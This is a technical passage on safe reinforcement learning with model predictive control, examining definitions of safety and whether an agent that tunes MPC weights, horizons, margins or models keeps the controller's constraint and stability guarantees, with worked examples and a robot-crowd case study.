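The combination of an agent and an MPC belongs to this class if the agent inherits the MPC's hard-constraint guarantee. That the agent inherits it is a level III claim, and evidence that a trained agent rarely breaks a limit cannot establish it.

The proof needs a conformant model, one whose predictions include everything the real plant can do. Without such a model, Krasowski and colleagues say, provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable. Gros and Zanon write the doubt about the model into the definition itself. For them, the safety of a policy is

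$$\sigma = \Pr\big(x_i\in\mathbb{X}\;\text{ for all } i \;\big|\; \mathcal{D}\big),$$

the probability that the state stays in the permitted set for ever, given $\mathcal{D}$. The symbol $\mathcal{D}$ stands for everything the engineer knows about the plant, both measurements and prior knowledge. They would ideally want $\sigma=1$, but they argue that nobody can guarantee this without perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Any finite set of measurements is compatible with many different plants, and the policy may fail on some of them.

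A robust MPC needs only a correct disturbance bound, not perfect knowledge. But no one can be certain of such a bound on a real plant either, so the practical conclusion still holds.

This probability has a different meaning from the $p$ in a chance constraint. A chance constraint describes randomness in the plant, such as gusts of wind, which varies from run to run. For a robust MPC, most of the doubt in $\sigma$ is about whether the model is right. Suppose a manufacturer installs the same robust MPC in a thousand identical cars and is 99.9% sure of the disturbance bound. It is very likely that no car will leave the road, but there is a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong for all of them.

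According to Gros and Zanon, engineers can estimate $\sigma$ by running the real plant, simulating it with a deliberately pessimistic model, or designing a policy that is safe for everything such a model allows.

Running the plant requires an enormous amount of data. Suppose that an engineer begins by treating every failure rate per run between zero and one as equally likely, and then observes $n$ independent clean runs. The probability that the next $m$ runs are clean too is

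$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after 1,000 clean runs the probability that the next 1,000 will all be clean is one half, and the probability that every future run will be clean is zero. If the engineer instead starts with a 50% probability that the policy never fails, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates, the same 1,000 runs raise the probability that it never fails to 99.9%. The answer therefore depends on what the engineer was justified in believing before the runs, and a model of the plant is one way to justify such a belief.

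With a pessimistic simulator, the estimate converges to a lower bound on $\sigma$ as the number of simulated runs grows, but Gros and Zanon point out that a formal certificate of strong safety would in principle take infinitely many runs. They therefore choose robust MPC, whose $\sigma$ is at least the probability that the model is pessimistic enough. For plants that run indefinitely, this is close to the provable safety of Krasowski and colleagues, whose guarantee requires a conformant model, but Gros and Zanon also consider how likely the model is to meet that condition.

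### During training and after it

An agent that satisfies any of these formulas after training may still violate it during training. Wachi and colleagues record when the guarantee of each algorithm in their survey applies. Among the algorithms that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training. Several others have one after convergence, once learning has settled on a final policy. Most, including the well-known constrained policy optimisation, have no guarantee in either phase. By contrast, for fixed limits that must hold at every step with probability one, seven of the eight algorithms listed have a guarantee in both phases.

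Safe exploration needs information that the agent has not gathered itself. García and Fernández explain that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. A helicopter learning to hover cannot recover from a crash, so its first serious mistake may end the training. The missing information can come from a model, a human teacher or a set of states already known to be safe.

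Training in a simulator or from recorded data avoids this danger because nothing real can crash. The racing agent of Zarrouki and colleagues learned in simulation, so violations during its training harmed nobody. Such an agent needs to be safe after training, when it runs on the real plant. A guarantee that holds only "after convergence" may not cover this, because engineers usually stop training when the results look good or the computing time runs out, which may happen before the agent converges. An agent that keeps learning in operation needs the stronger kind of guarantee, which also holds during training.

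### Respecting limits and settling down

Some authors also include stability in safety. Brunke and colleagues list stability guarantees among their safety constraints, and Kushwaha and Biron use "safety" for both stability and constraint satisfaction. Schoellig and colleagues use "safety" only for satisfying the constraints over time and treat stability separately.

The separation is useful because each property can hold without the other. The toy car with the growing steering weight stayed on the road but never reached its line. A real car that approaches the line too fast may cross it and go over the opposite edge of the road before settling, so it converges to its target but breaks a constraint on the way.

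Whether instability is dangerous depends on the plant. A hovering drone that loses stability crashes, while instability in a building's temperature is at worst a nuisance if the temperature stays within the comfort range. A paper that proves stability therefore shows safety only if it also explains how instability would cause harm and why the stable motion avoids other dangers.

### Why researchers use the weaker definitions

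The weaker definitions are popular for good reasons. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the main advantage of soft constraints is that the agent learns about safety from experience and so needs no explicit model of the plant. They see high potential for such methods where unsafe actions cause no major damage. Budgets on expected cost are also easy to compute with. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the safety cost $c$ adds up over time just as the reward does, so an algorithm can subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward and train as usual, raising the weight $\lambda$ if the agent exceeds its budget. Whole-trajectory chance constraints are much harder to handle, and most methods approximate them.

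Strict definitions can also be impractical. Schoellig and colleagues note that, under uncertainty, strict constraints may be impossible to satisfy or may make the controller excessively conservative. Suppose the system $x^+=x+u+w$ has the limit $x\le 1$, and $w$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.033. Because $w$ has no upper bound, no margin can provide a hard guarantee. With a margin of 0.1, a plant operating as close to the limit as the margin allows exceeds it with a probability of about 0.0012 at each step. Doubling the margin reduces this to about one in a billion, but keeps the plant further from what may be its most profitable operating point. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods for cases like this, where engineers cannot enclose the errors in a bounded set.

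Evidence is mixed on how much caution reduces reward. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger in which one policy earns about 311 on average but only 44 in the worst case, while the other earns about 310 in both. Choosing the policy with the better worst case lowers the average by only about 1. They also report that Gaskett tested worst-case learning in a simulated world with a cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Wachi and colleagues expect that requiring constraints to hold with probability one will generally reduce the reward.

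A budget makes most sense when harm accumulates and people can repair it or pay for it. Examples are wear on a valve, hours of discomfort in an office or energy use above a target. An average is a poor measure for collisions, because runs without a collision don't undo an injury in another run. García and Fernández similarly criticize methods of this type for not preventing fatal consequences in the short term, and add that the threshold is hard to choose because it easily ends up too permissive or too restrictive.

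Putting safety into the reward has its own problems. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward may omit an important detail, and that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in unfamiliar states. An agent may also learn to act safely but ignore its task.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Engineers who certify machinery use "safety" in another sense. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is for people who write international standards and defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC's earlier wording was "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but the meaning has changed little because the 2014 guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, still refers to freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO/IEC's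 *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in such systems, uses the newer wording.

Harm in this vocabulary means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If $P_j$ and $S_j$ are the probability and severity of the harm from hazard $j$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of combinations that society tolerates in the given context, one can write the definition as

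$$(P_j,S_j)\in\mathcal{T}\quad\text{for every hazard } j .$$

This definition does not require zero risk. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets the lowest failure rate that designers may use as a target for a single safety-related system in continuous operation at one dangerous failure per billion hours. The agent in the 1,000-step example, at ten steps per second, would break its constraint 36 times an hour. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many constraint violations hurt nobody, and designers have to find out which ones are dangerous.

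The formulas of safe reinforcement learning take a constraint $g$ or a set $\mathbb{X}$ as given. In functional safety, engineers first have to find the hazards. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, they start with a product's likely users, intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify every hazard from installation to disposal, estimate the risk of each and reduce any risk that is not tolerable. Nobody can say whether a set of constraints covers the dangers until this work is done. An MPC that provably keeps a car on the road can still drive it into a pedestrian standing on the road. If the owner attaches a heavy trailer, which is easy to foresee, the stopping distance in the terminal set becomes wrong.

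A controller can also break a hard constraint without creating a hazard, as when a building controller lets an office cool to a tenth of a degree below its comfort limit. Enforcing a constraint can even introduce a new danger. If a car brakes sharply to keep its distance from an obstacle, the car behind may run into it. ISO/IEC ask standards writers to make sure that a measure against one risk does not produce another intolerable one.

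Krasowski and colleagues also note that researchers often prove only "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others as failures of the agent. This is reasonable for deciding whether the agent is to blame. But the definition of harm in Guide 51 makes no exception for accidents that are someone else's fault, and a full risk assessment has to include them.

ISO/IEC also advise against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, because people tend to take it as a promise that there is no risk. They recommend naming the objective instead, for example "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". By the same rule, a "safe" steering agent would be described as one that keeps the car within one metre of the line, provided the disturbance stays below 0.1 metres per step.

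## Does an agent that chooses the parameters inherit the guarantees?

An agent that can change only the cost weights of an MPC cannot make it break a hard constraint. This is the best case for inheritance, and it follows almost directly from the shifted-plan proof, which never uses the cost. Write $\theta$ for the weights the agent has chosen, $z$ for a plan, and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ for the set of plans that start at the state $x$, obey the model and the constraints, and end in the terminal set. The MPC solves

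$$\min_{z\,\in\,\mathcal{F}(x)} J_\theta(z).$$

The weights appear in the cost $J_\theta$ but not in the set of feasible plans $\mathcal{F}(x)$, so the solver picks from the same plans whatever weights the agent chooses, and every one of those plans respects the limits. The shifted plan therefore remains available even if the agent changes every weight between steps. As long as the other premises of the proof hold, the plant stays within its constraints for any sequence of weights.

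Gros and Zanon make the same observation about robust MPC. If learning is not allowed to change the model or the safety constraints, the set of states from which the problem has a solution does not depend on the parameters. They add that this restriction does not, in principle, rule out the optimal policy, because they showed earlier that adjusting the cost alone can recover it. But that requires a flexible cost function, and many agents choose only a few weights on squared errors.

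The inherited properties that Schoellig and colleagues mention concern the narrower case of tuning by Bayesian optimisation, so their remark doesn't automatically extend to an agent that picks new parameters at every step. Bayesian optimisation tries one set of parameters in a closed-loop experiment, records the performance, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. Each experiment runs an ordinary controller with constant parameters, which has whatever guarantees those parameters support. A bad set may support none, which is why safety during tuning is a research topic of its own.

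An agent that can change only the cost still needs limits on its choices. Zarrouki and colleagues warn that arbitrary weights can make the MPC problem badly scaled or non-convex, or leave it without a finite solution. For example, a negative weight on the distance from the line would reward the car for leaving it. Their bounds on the weights therefore also help the solver return a plan, which the proof assumes it will do.

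The agent must also explore by varying the weights, because noise added to the MPC's output bypasses the constraints. In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026), a network predicts the MPC parameters from the state, and the training noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so the applied input can exceed any limit in the MPC problem.

### Stability depends on the weights

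Consider a plant whose deviation $x$ doubles at every step if nothing acts on it, somewhat like the tilt of a falling pole:

$$x^+ = 2x+u, \qquad |x|\le 1, \qquad |u|\le 1 .$$

The whole permitted range $|x|\le 1$ can serve as the terminal set, because even at $x=1$ the full input $u=-1$ holds the plant where it is. Give the MPC a one-step horizon and the cost $q(2x+u)^2+ru^2$. As long as no limit interferes, the best input is $u=-2qx/(q+r)$, which gives

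$$x^+=\frac{2r}{q+r}\,x .$$

A small deviation halves at every step with $q=3$ and $r=1$, but grows by half with $q=1$ and $r=3$. In the second case, a plant that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, 0.23, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.76, and then to 1, where the constraint stops it. The MPC then applies its full input indefinitely to hold the plant there.

Both settings have fixed, positive weights and satisfy every constraint at every step. But the second is unstable because its terminal cost is too small to meet the decrease condition. It also leaves the state at 1, the only point where the actuator has no spare capacity. Any outward disturbance would push the state past 1, and no permitted input could bring it back. So an agent that can change only the weights can still remove all margin for error while the constraint proof for the exact model remains valid.

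Researchers who want stability therefore have to add it. *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning* (2024) uses Bayesian optimisation to tune a neural network that serves as the MPC's cost function. The search includes Lyapunov conditions as constraints, so that the final cost function satisfies them along the resulting trajectory, which is weaker than satisfying them at every state the plant might visit. The paper leaves probabilistic guarantees that also cover the learning phase to future work.

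### When the terminal set moves with the weights

The argument for inheritance depends on the terminal set staying fixed, but a common design method computes that set from the weights. The engineer works out the feedback rule $u=-Kx$ that would be optimal for those weights without constraints. The terminal set is then a region in which this rule respects all limits and keeps the state inside, and the terminal cost is the cost of following the rule forever. The method is convenient because the same rule makes the set invariant and satisfies the decrease condition. In a simulated example by Gros and Zanon, the gain $K$, the tightened constraints and the terminal set are all functions of the learned parameters, which include the weights.

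The doubling plant shows the consequence. Take the stage cost $qx^2+ru^2$ with $r=1$. The optimal gain is 1.62 for $q=1$ and 1.86 for $q=10$. The rule may not ask for an input larger than 1, so the terminal set is $|x|\le 1/K$, which is 0.62 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. With a one-step horizon, the MPC problem has a solution for deviations up to

$$\frac{1+1/K}{2},$$

or 0.81 and 0.77. At a deviation of 0.8 there is a plan for $q=1$ and none for $q=10$. An agent that raises the tracking weight at that moment seems to change only the cost, but it has removed every feasible plan. (What the software should check before accepting such a change is a matter for the next section.)

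For this plant, the optimal gain stays below 2 for all positive weights, so the smaller set $|x|\le 0.5$ is invariant under all of these feedback rules. If the engineer fixes this as the terminal set and lets the software recompute only the terminal cost, the constraints hold for every sequence of weights, and the closed loop is also stable for each fixed choice of weights. This reduces the operating range, because the problem now has a solution only for $|x|\le 0.75$. On plants with many states, it is harder to find one set that works for all the permitted weights, and that set may be small.

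### The parameters one by one

Many agents adjust more than the weights. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, list the horizon, constraint sets, terminal cost and prediction model among the things reinforcement learning can tune. They conclude that when learning guides the MPC in this way, "feasibility is put at risk". The table takes each parameter separately and assumes that the rest of the design is sound and unchanged.

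| Parameter the agent changes | Do the constraints still hold? | Does stability survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Stage weights | Yes, if the constraints are hard and the terminal set stays fixed | Only if the terminal cost still satisfies the decrease condition. Varying the weights during operation can also prevent convergence |
| Terminal cost | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if it satisfies the decrease condition for the current stage weights |
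| Slack penalties | Only if the penalty exceeds a threshold that depends on the other weights, and a plan within the limits exists | Not automatically, because the penalty is part of the cost |
| Horizon | Yes with an invariant terminal set, as long as the new horizon still allows a plan. Without a terminal set, a short horizon can lead to a violation | Yes for each fixed horizon with a suitable terminal set and cost. Without them, the horizon has to be long enough |
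| Safety margin | Only if the margin still covers the disturbance and still allows a plan | Yes for a fixed margin, if the target and a suitable terminal set fit inside the tightened limits |
| Model | Only if the new predictions still cover what the plant does | Only if, in addition, the terminal cost fits the new model |
| Reference | Yes, if the reference enters only the cost. A terminal set centred on the reference moves with it | Yes for a fixed reference that the plant can hold, with suitable terminal conditions. A reference that keeps moving gives the plant nowhere to settle |

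The rows for the horizon, margin, model and reference differ from the first two because these parameters can change $\mathcal{F}(x)$ itself. Suppose, for example, that every plan for the braking car must end with the car stopped. If the agent cuts the horizon from two seconds to one at 10 m/s, perhaps to save computing time, the solver has no feasible plan.

A safety margin can be too large as well as too small, so a more cautious agent doesn't always make the controller safer. Take the earlier system $x^+=x+u+w$, with disturbances up to 0.1, inputs up to 0.3 and a limit of 1. If the agent reduces the margin to 0.05, the state can reach 1.05. But if it raises the margin to 0.5 when the state is 0.9, no plan can meet the constraint, because the state would have to reach 0.5 in one step and the input can bring it only to 0.6.

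Control over the model is the most dangerous of these powers. If the agent sets the car's braking strength to 8 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 5, the computed stopping distance from 10 m/s falls from 10 metres to 6.25. A car 8 metres from the wall now passes the terminal condition, which it correctly failed before. A reward for speed would encourage this error. Reiter and colleagues write that MPC can guarantee constraint satisfaction "related to a particular environment model", so an agent that chooses the model also determines which plant the guarantee applies to.

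Gros and Zanon allow only models whose predicted sets contain every transition observed so far. In their example, the agent learns the shape of the disturbance set but not the coefficients of the linear model, because checking new coefficients would require storing very large amounts of data. In *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC*, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2026) begin with a scheme that tunes the prediction model for performance along with the other parameters, but they consider it more practical to use the best current estimate of the real dynamics.

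When an agent chooses the reference, whether the guarantees still hold depends on the controller's design. In *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024), the solver chooses a steady state for the plan to end in, and the outside reference appears only in a cost term for its difference from that steady state. An agent can therefore request an impossible position without making the problem infeasible. By contrast, the terminal feedback rule in Gros and Zanon's example steers the plant towards the reference, so the terminal set depends on the reference, and they require the reference to be a steady state of the model.

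### How a tracking weight can break a soft limit

Slack turns a limit into a price, and whether the price is high enough depends on the other weights. Suppose a plant should be as close as possible to 2 but has a soft limit at 1. The MPC problem, reduced to a single number, is

$$\min_{x,\,s}\; q(x-2)^2+\lambda s \quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le 1+s,\quad s\ge 0 .$$

Slack costs money, so the solver uses no more than it needs. For $x$ between 1 and 2 that means $s=x-1$, and the cost becomes $q(x-2)^2+\lambda(x-1)$. Its derivative is

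$$2q(x-2)+\lambda .$$

At the limit, $x=1$, this equals $\lambda-2q$. If $\lambda\ge 2q$, moving past the limit never lowers the cost, so the solution is $x=1$. If $\lambda<2q$, the solver goes past the limit until the derivative reaches zero, at

$$x=2-\frac{\lambda}{2q}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, the tracking weight $q=1$ gives $x=1$, and the limit holds. With $q=10$, the threshold rises to 20, above $\lambda$, and the solution is $x=1.5$. The plant now exceeds the limit by 0.5, even though the agent has changed neither the limit nor the slack penalty and a solution within the limit still exists. An agent rewarded for getting close to 2 would have an incentive to raise $q$.

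The same effect changes an earlier conclusion about scale. Multiplying all of the toy car's weights by three left its steering unchanged. But if the objective also includes a fixed slack penalty, multiplying only the agent's weights by three makes the penalty for breaking any soft limit smaller relative to the other terms.

In a full MPC problem, the threshold is the largest Lagrange multiplier of the constraints. A multiplier measures how fast the optimal cost would fall if a limit were relaxed slightly. In the example, this rate is $2q$. A penalty is exact if it is large enough that the solver uses slack only when it has to, and *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) states conditions for this in convex problems. The penalty has to exceed the multipliers at every state from which the controller may have to plan. *Receding-horizon Stochastic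 Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains that the largest multiplier over these states is difficult to compute even for a fixed cost, because the conditions that define the multipliers are non-convex and an explicit description of the states is not always available.

Bounding the agent's weights makes it easier to choose a large enough penalty. If $q$ can never exceed 10, a penalty of at least 20 protects the limit in the small example for every choice the agent can make. Alternatively, the software can set $\lambda=2q$ or higher each time the agent changes $q$. Choosing an enormous penalty is less attractive. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear penalty may do harm. If the penalty is extremely large, the solver can no longer detect changes in the rest of the cost, and the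 agent's weights have no effect.

A purely squared penalty never makes a limit exact. If $\lambda s^2$ replaces $\lambda s$ in the example, the solution is

$$x=1+\frac{q}{q+\lambda},$$

which exceeds 1 for all positive weights. With $\lambda=10$, it is 1.09 for $q=1$ and 1.5 for $q=10$. The reason is that the first tiny bit of slack is almost free, while the gain from moving towards the target is not.

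### Why a problem that always has a solution may still be unsafe

As in the braking car example, an MPC with soft constraints can return a plan that ends beyond the wall. So even if the solver always finds a solution with the weights the agent chooses, those weights may still lead to a crash.

Zuliani and colleagues use slack in this way so that their MPC problem has a solution for any parameters the tuning algorithm tries. The slack penalties may depend on the tuned parameters. The tuning objective also penalizes how far the real trajectory goes outside the permitted states, averaged over disturbances and starting points. They accurately describe the outcome as satisfying the state constraints "on average" and leave safety to separate work.

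The soft tracking MPC puts a hard limit only on the first input of its plan, and later inputs may exceed the actuator's limits at a penalty. Suppose such a controller handles the car that is 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The solver may return a plan that brakes at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second and at 6.5 m/s² after that. The predicted positions are safe, since the plan stops the car 8 centimetres short of the wall, but the brakes cannot deliver 6.5 m/s², so the real car hits it.

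Engineers can recover some of the lost information by checking the slack values. If they are all zero and the plan ends in an invariant terminal set, the plan also solves the hard problem, so the usual guarantee applies at that step. Positive slack means either that no safe plan exists or that the agent's weights penalize violations too lightly to prevent them. Solving the problem again with a much larger penalty would help distinguish the two cases.

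### An agent that sets its own safety distance

*SRL-MPC* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change a safety requirement directly. Robots of different shapes have to reach their goals in a crowded space of 10 by 10 metres. Each robot runs its own MPC, which plans half a second ahead. Ten times a second, the agent adjusts three parameters: a weight on following the path, a weight on control effort, and the distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ that the robot should keep from others. It can set this distance between 0.2 and 1.0 metres and change it by at most 0.1 metres per step.

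The original planning problem has a hard constraint that limits how quickly the gap to another robot may close, measured relative to the safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$. While driving, the robots solve a version that replaces this constraint with a squared penalty with a weight of 100, because the hard version may have no solution in a dense crowd. The penalty covers the three nearest neighbours over three prediction steps, and the plan has no terminal set. The agent can therefore weaken collision avoidance by raising the path weight relative to the fixed penalty weight or by reducing $d_{\text{safe}}$.

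Restoring the hard constraint would at best guarantee the robots a separation of 0.2 metres, the smallest distance the agent can select, rather than the distance it has currently selected. Even that guarantee would require a feasible plan at every step, and the agent could leave the robots without one by raising $d_{\text{safe}}$ from 0.3 to 0.4 metres when a neighbour is 0.3 metres away.

The reward has a similar weakness. Its safety term penalises a robot only when its nearest neighbour is closer than the agent's own $d_{\text{safe}}$. At a distance of 0.3 metres, the penalty is 0.75 per step if $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 1.0 metre and zero if it is 0.2 metres. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty by lowering $d_{\text{safe}}$ instead of moving away. A separate collision penalty of 80, twice the bonus for reaching the goal, still strongly discourages contact.

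Han and colleagues compared the agent with two versions of the same MPC that did not use learning. One had fixed, hand-tuned parameters. The other used a simple rule to set them: the safety distance was normally 0.3 metres, but when the robot was stuck, the rule reduced it to 0.2 and made the robot follow the path more strongly. Each row of the table covers 100 simulated episodes, and an episode counted as a success only if every robot arrived.

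| Robots | Parameters set by | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hand, fixed | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | Simple rule | 85 | 1 | 14 |
| 20 | Agent | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| 25 | Hand, fixed | 68 | 13 | 19 |
| 25 | Simple rule | 75 | 2 | 23 |
| 25 | Agent | 92 | 6 | 2 |

The agent was clearly better at getting all the robots to their goals. Its whole improvement over the simple rule came from fewer timeouts, though, and it had more collisions than the rule did. The difference in collisions is only a few episodes, so it is weak evidence that the agent is more dangerous. Han and colleagues credit the learned parameters mainly with reducing timeouts, and the barrier penalty with avoiding collisions.

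Some of the collisions may happen because the robots solve the planning problem only approximately. At each step, the software alternates between updating the geometry and updating the plan, normally for one round. With four rounds, there were no collisions in 100 episodes with 20 robots, but computing time rose from 9.5 to 37 milliseconds per robot per step. That result is still compatible with collisions in up to about 3% of episodes.

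Han and colleagues also delayed different parts of the loop in tests with 15 robots. When the agent's parameters arrived half a second late, there were no collisions in 100 episodes. When the MPC's control inputs arrived 0.3 seconds late, 98 episodes ended in a collision. In this system, avoiding collisions seems to depend much more on timely control inputs from the MPC than on timely parameters from the agent.

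Performance was worse in layouts that the agent had not seen in training. When robots had to swap places across a circle, 44 of 100 episodes ended in a collision if the solver ran for one round, and 17 did if it ran for two. Six real robots collided in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for ORCA, a widely used collision-avoidance method that does not use learning. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

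## What must hold when parameters change during operation?

Switching between two controllers can be unsafe and unstable even if each controller is safe and stable on its own. Each controller's guarantee applies only from certain states, and each stability proof relies on using the same cost function at every step. The doubling plant $x^+=2x+u$ from earlier illustrates the first limitation. At a deviation of 0.8, the MPC with a tracking weight of 1 has a plan, but the one with a weight of 10 has none, so switching to the second MPC there leaves the controller without a plan. Gros and Zanon point out that a learning algorithm can therefore endanger the plant by changing parameters at the wrong moment, even if it checks every set it proposes.

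### Switching only where the new problem has a solution

Write $\mathcal{X}_\theta$ for the set of states from which the MPC problem with parameters $\theta$ has a solution. Theorem 1 of Gros and Zanon requires every set of parameters in use to define a robust MPC that is recursively feasible when its parameters stay fixed, with a model that covers what the plant can do. The plant must also start in a state from which the first problem has a solution. Finally, every change from $\theta_p$ to $\theta_{p+1}$ must take place in a state $x$ with

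$$x\in\mathcal{X}_{\theta_{p+1}} .$$

The probability that the plant then satisfies its constraints throughout is at least the probability that the model is wide enough. Between changes, the shifted-plan argument applies as usual. At a change, the new problem has a solution, so the argument starts again from there.

The set $\mathcal{X}_\theta$ is hard to compute for a plant with many states, but the software does not need it. At each step it can solve the problem with both the old and the proposed parameters, in parallel if the hardware allows. If the proposed problem has a solution, the software applies its input and adopts the new parameters. Otherwise it applies the input from the old problem and tries again at the next step. For the doubling plant at a deviation of 0.8, the software would keep the weight of 1 for one more step. The full input would bring the deviation down to 0.6, where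 the problem with a weight of 10 has a solution, and the software could then adopt that weight.

Theorem 1 holds regardless of where the parameters come from, so it covers a frozen agent that outputs new parameters at every step indefinitely. With the parallel test, the agent's output is only a request, and the constraints hold for any sequence of requests, even random ones. The test therefore extends inheritance to parameters that change the set of feasible plans, such as the horizon or the safety margin.

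A solution in the parallel test shows only that a plan exists now, not that the new controller is sound. The braking car with a one-second horizon and no terminal set had a plan at its first step, so its controller would have passed the test and the car would still have hit the wall. Engineers have to exclude such parameters beforehand, for example by limiting the agent to designs with a valid terminal set.

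### Changes that never become admissible

The old controller may hold the plant in a state from which the new problem has no solution. The software then waits forever, and learning stops. Gros and Zanon propose two ways to avoid this.

The simpler one is backtracking. The learning algorithm proposes new parameters using a step size $\alpha=1$, and the software runs the parallel test at each time step. After $n$ failures, it multiplies $\alpha$ by a factor such as 0.9 and computes a new proposal closer to the current parameters. Gros and Zanon prove that, as $\alpha$ shrinks, the probability of waiting forever falls to at most the probability that the model is wrong. For a very small change, the old and new feasible sets almost coincide. The change would stay blocked only if the plant remained forever in the thin region between them, and random disturbances would eventually push it out.

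The proof requires that those disturbances affect every state and that the feasible set be bounded and vary continuously with the parameters. Cost weights and margins can usually meet the continuity condition, but a horizon cannot because it is a whole number of steps.

The alternative is to build the condition into the choice of parameters. Let $\mathcal{R}_\theta(x_i,u_i)$ be the set of states that the plant could reach at the next step, given its current state, the input it is about to receive and the disturbances that $\theta$ allows for. In a slightly simplified form, the update solves

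$$\min_{\theta}\;\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2+\nabla J(\theta_i)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{R}_\theta(x_i,u_i)\subseteq\mathcal{X}_\theta ,$$

along with the requirement that $\theta$ defines a sound controller. The first term keeps the change small, and the second favours changes that lower the long-run cost $J$. Whichever of the anticipated states the plant reaches, the new problem will have a solution there. This allows an update at every time step, and under similar assumptions Gros and Zanon show that it does not block learning forever either.

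Both methods develop ideas that the same two researchers, Zanon and Gros, listed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019). They noted that the usual proof of recursive feasibility is valid only for fixed parameters. They suggested updating only when the new problem is feasible, shortening the step until it is, or adding feasibility as a constraint on learning. Their learning step was already a constrained optimisation that had to keep the cost matrices positive definite, so that the MPC remained easy to solve, and choose a disturbance set containing every disturbance observed so far.

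This last requirement can force an immediate parameter change. If the plant experiences a disturbance outside the assumed set, the software has to enlarge the set, which tightens the constraints and may leave the MPC without a solution. Keeping the old parameters is no longer safe, because they are inconsistent with the new measurement. Zanon and Gros soften the state constraints in such cases and acknowledge that safety may be lost temporarily. They had no infeasible updates in their simulations, but recalculating the margins took about twice as long as solving the MPC problem in their partly optimised Matlab code.

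### An example with one state

Gros and Zanon illustrate the two update methods with the plant

$$x^+=1.1x+0.1u+w,\qquad x\le 0.1,\qquad -10\le u\le 10-0.5K .$$

Without control, the state $x$ moves 10% further from zero at each step. The MPC follows the rule $u=-Kx+c$ as closely as its limits permit, and the learning algorithm adjusts $K$ and $c$. Because the cost function rewards high values of $x$, the best policy keeps the state just below its limit of 0.1.

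Learning starts from $K=2$ and $c=0$ and reaches the optimum, $K=11$ and $c=0.9$, in a single update. But the largest permitted input depends on $K$, and this update reduces it from 9 to 4.5. The simulation starts at $x=-8$. If the software applied the update there, the state would move to $-8.35$ even with the largest permitted input and no disturbance, and it would keep moving away from zero.

To find where the change is safe, call the largest input $U$ and the largest disturbance $\bar w$. The controller can stop the state from falling if $1.1x+0.1U-\bar w\ge x$, or

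$$x\ge -U+10\,\bar w .$$

The paper states a disturbance bound of $\bar w=0.1$, which is probably a misprint for $0.01$. A bound of $0.1$ gives lower limits of $-8$ for the initial parameters and $-3.5$ for the optimal ones, but the printed intervals, $[-8.9,\,0.1]$ and $[-4.4,\,0.1]$, are correct for $0.01$. The learned offset also fits $0.01$, because the optimal rule takes the state from 0 to 0.09 and leaves exactly 0.01 for the disturbance.

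For the parallel test to work here, the interval has to be an explicit constraint in the MPC problem. Without that constraint, the printed intervals would be unsafe. At $x=-4$, the software would accept the new parameters, and a constant disturbance of $-0.1$ would then push the state to $-4.05$, $-4.11$ and further down. The solver would not report infeasibility, because the problem as printed has no lower limit on the state and has a solution however far the state falls.

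With backtracking, the software kept the initial parameters at first, while $\alpha$ shrank and the state climbed. Under those parameters and without disturbances, the state would take 17 steps to enter the interval for the full update. The constrained method changed the parameters at every step and also reached the optimum, but the state took longer to get close to its limit. Each early increase in $K$ reduced the largest permitted input while the plant still needed that much input.

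### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Even if every change passes the parallel test, the plant may never settle. Consider an object that moves along a line without friction and whose acceleration is the input, so $\ddot x=u$. Its controller minimises the integral of $qx^2+u^2$ over all future time. With $v$ for the velocity, the optimal input is

$$u=-\sqrt{q}\,x-\sqrt2\,q^{1/4}\,v .$$

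An MPC whose terminal cost matches its weights behaves like this as long as no constraint is active and it samples fast enough. The object settles at zero for any fixed positive $q$, in well under a second with $q=10{,}000$ and in several seconds with $q=1$.

Suppose an agent alternates between these two weights. The object starts at rest, one metre from the target. With $q=10{,}000$, it accelerates hard, and after 0.111 seconds it is 0.64 metres from the target and moving towards it at 4.56 m/s. The agent then switches to $q=1$. The new controller brakes so gently that the object passes the target and comes to rest at $x=-1.69$, 1.267 seconds after the switch. If the agent repeats the pattern, the object next stops at 2.84 metres. Each round takes 1.38 seconds and multiplies the distance by 1.69, so after ten rounds the object is about 185 metres away.

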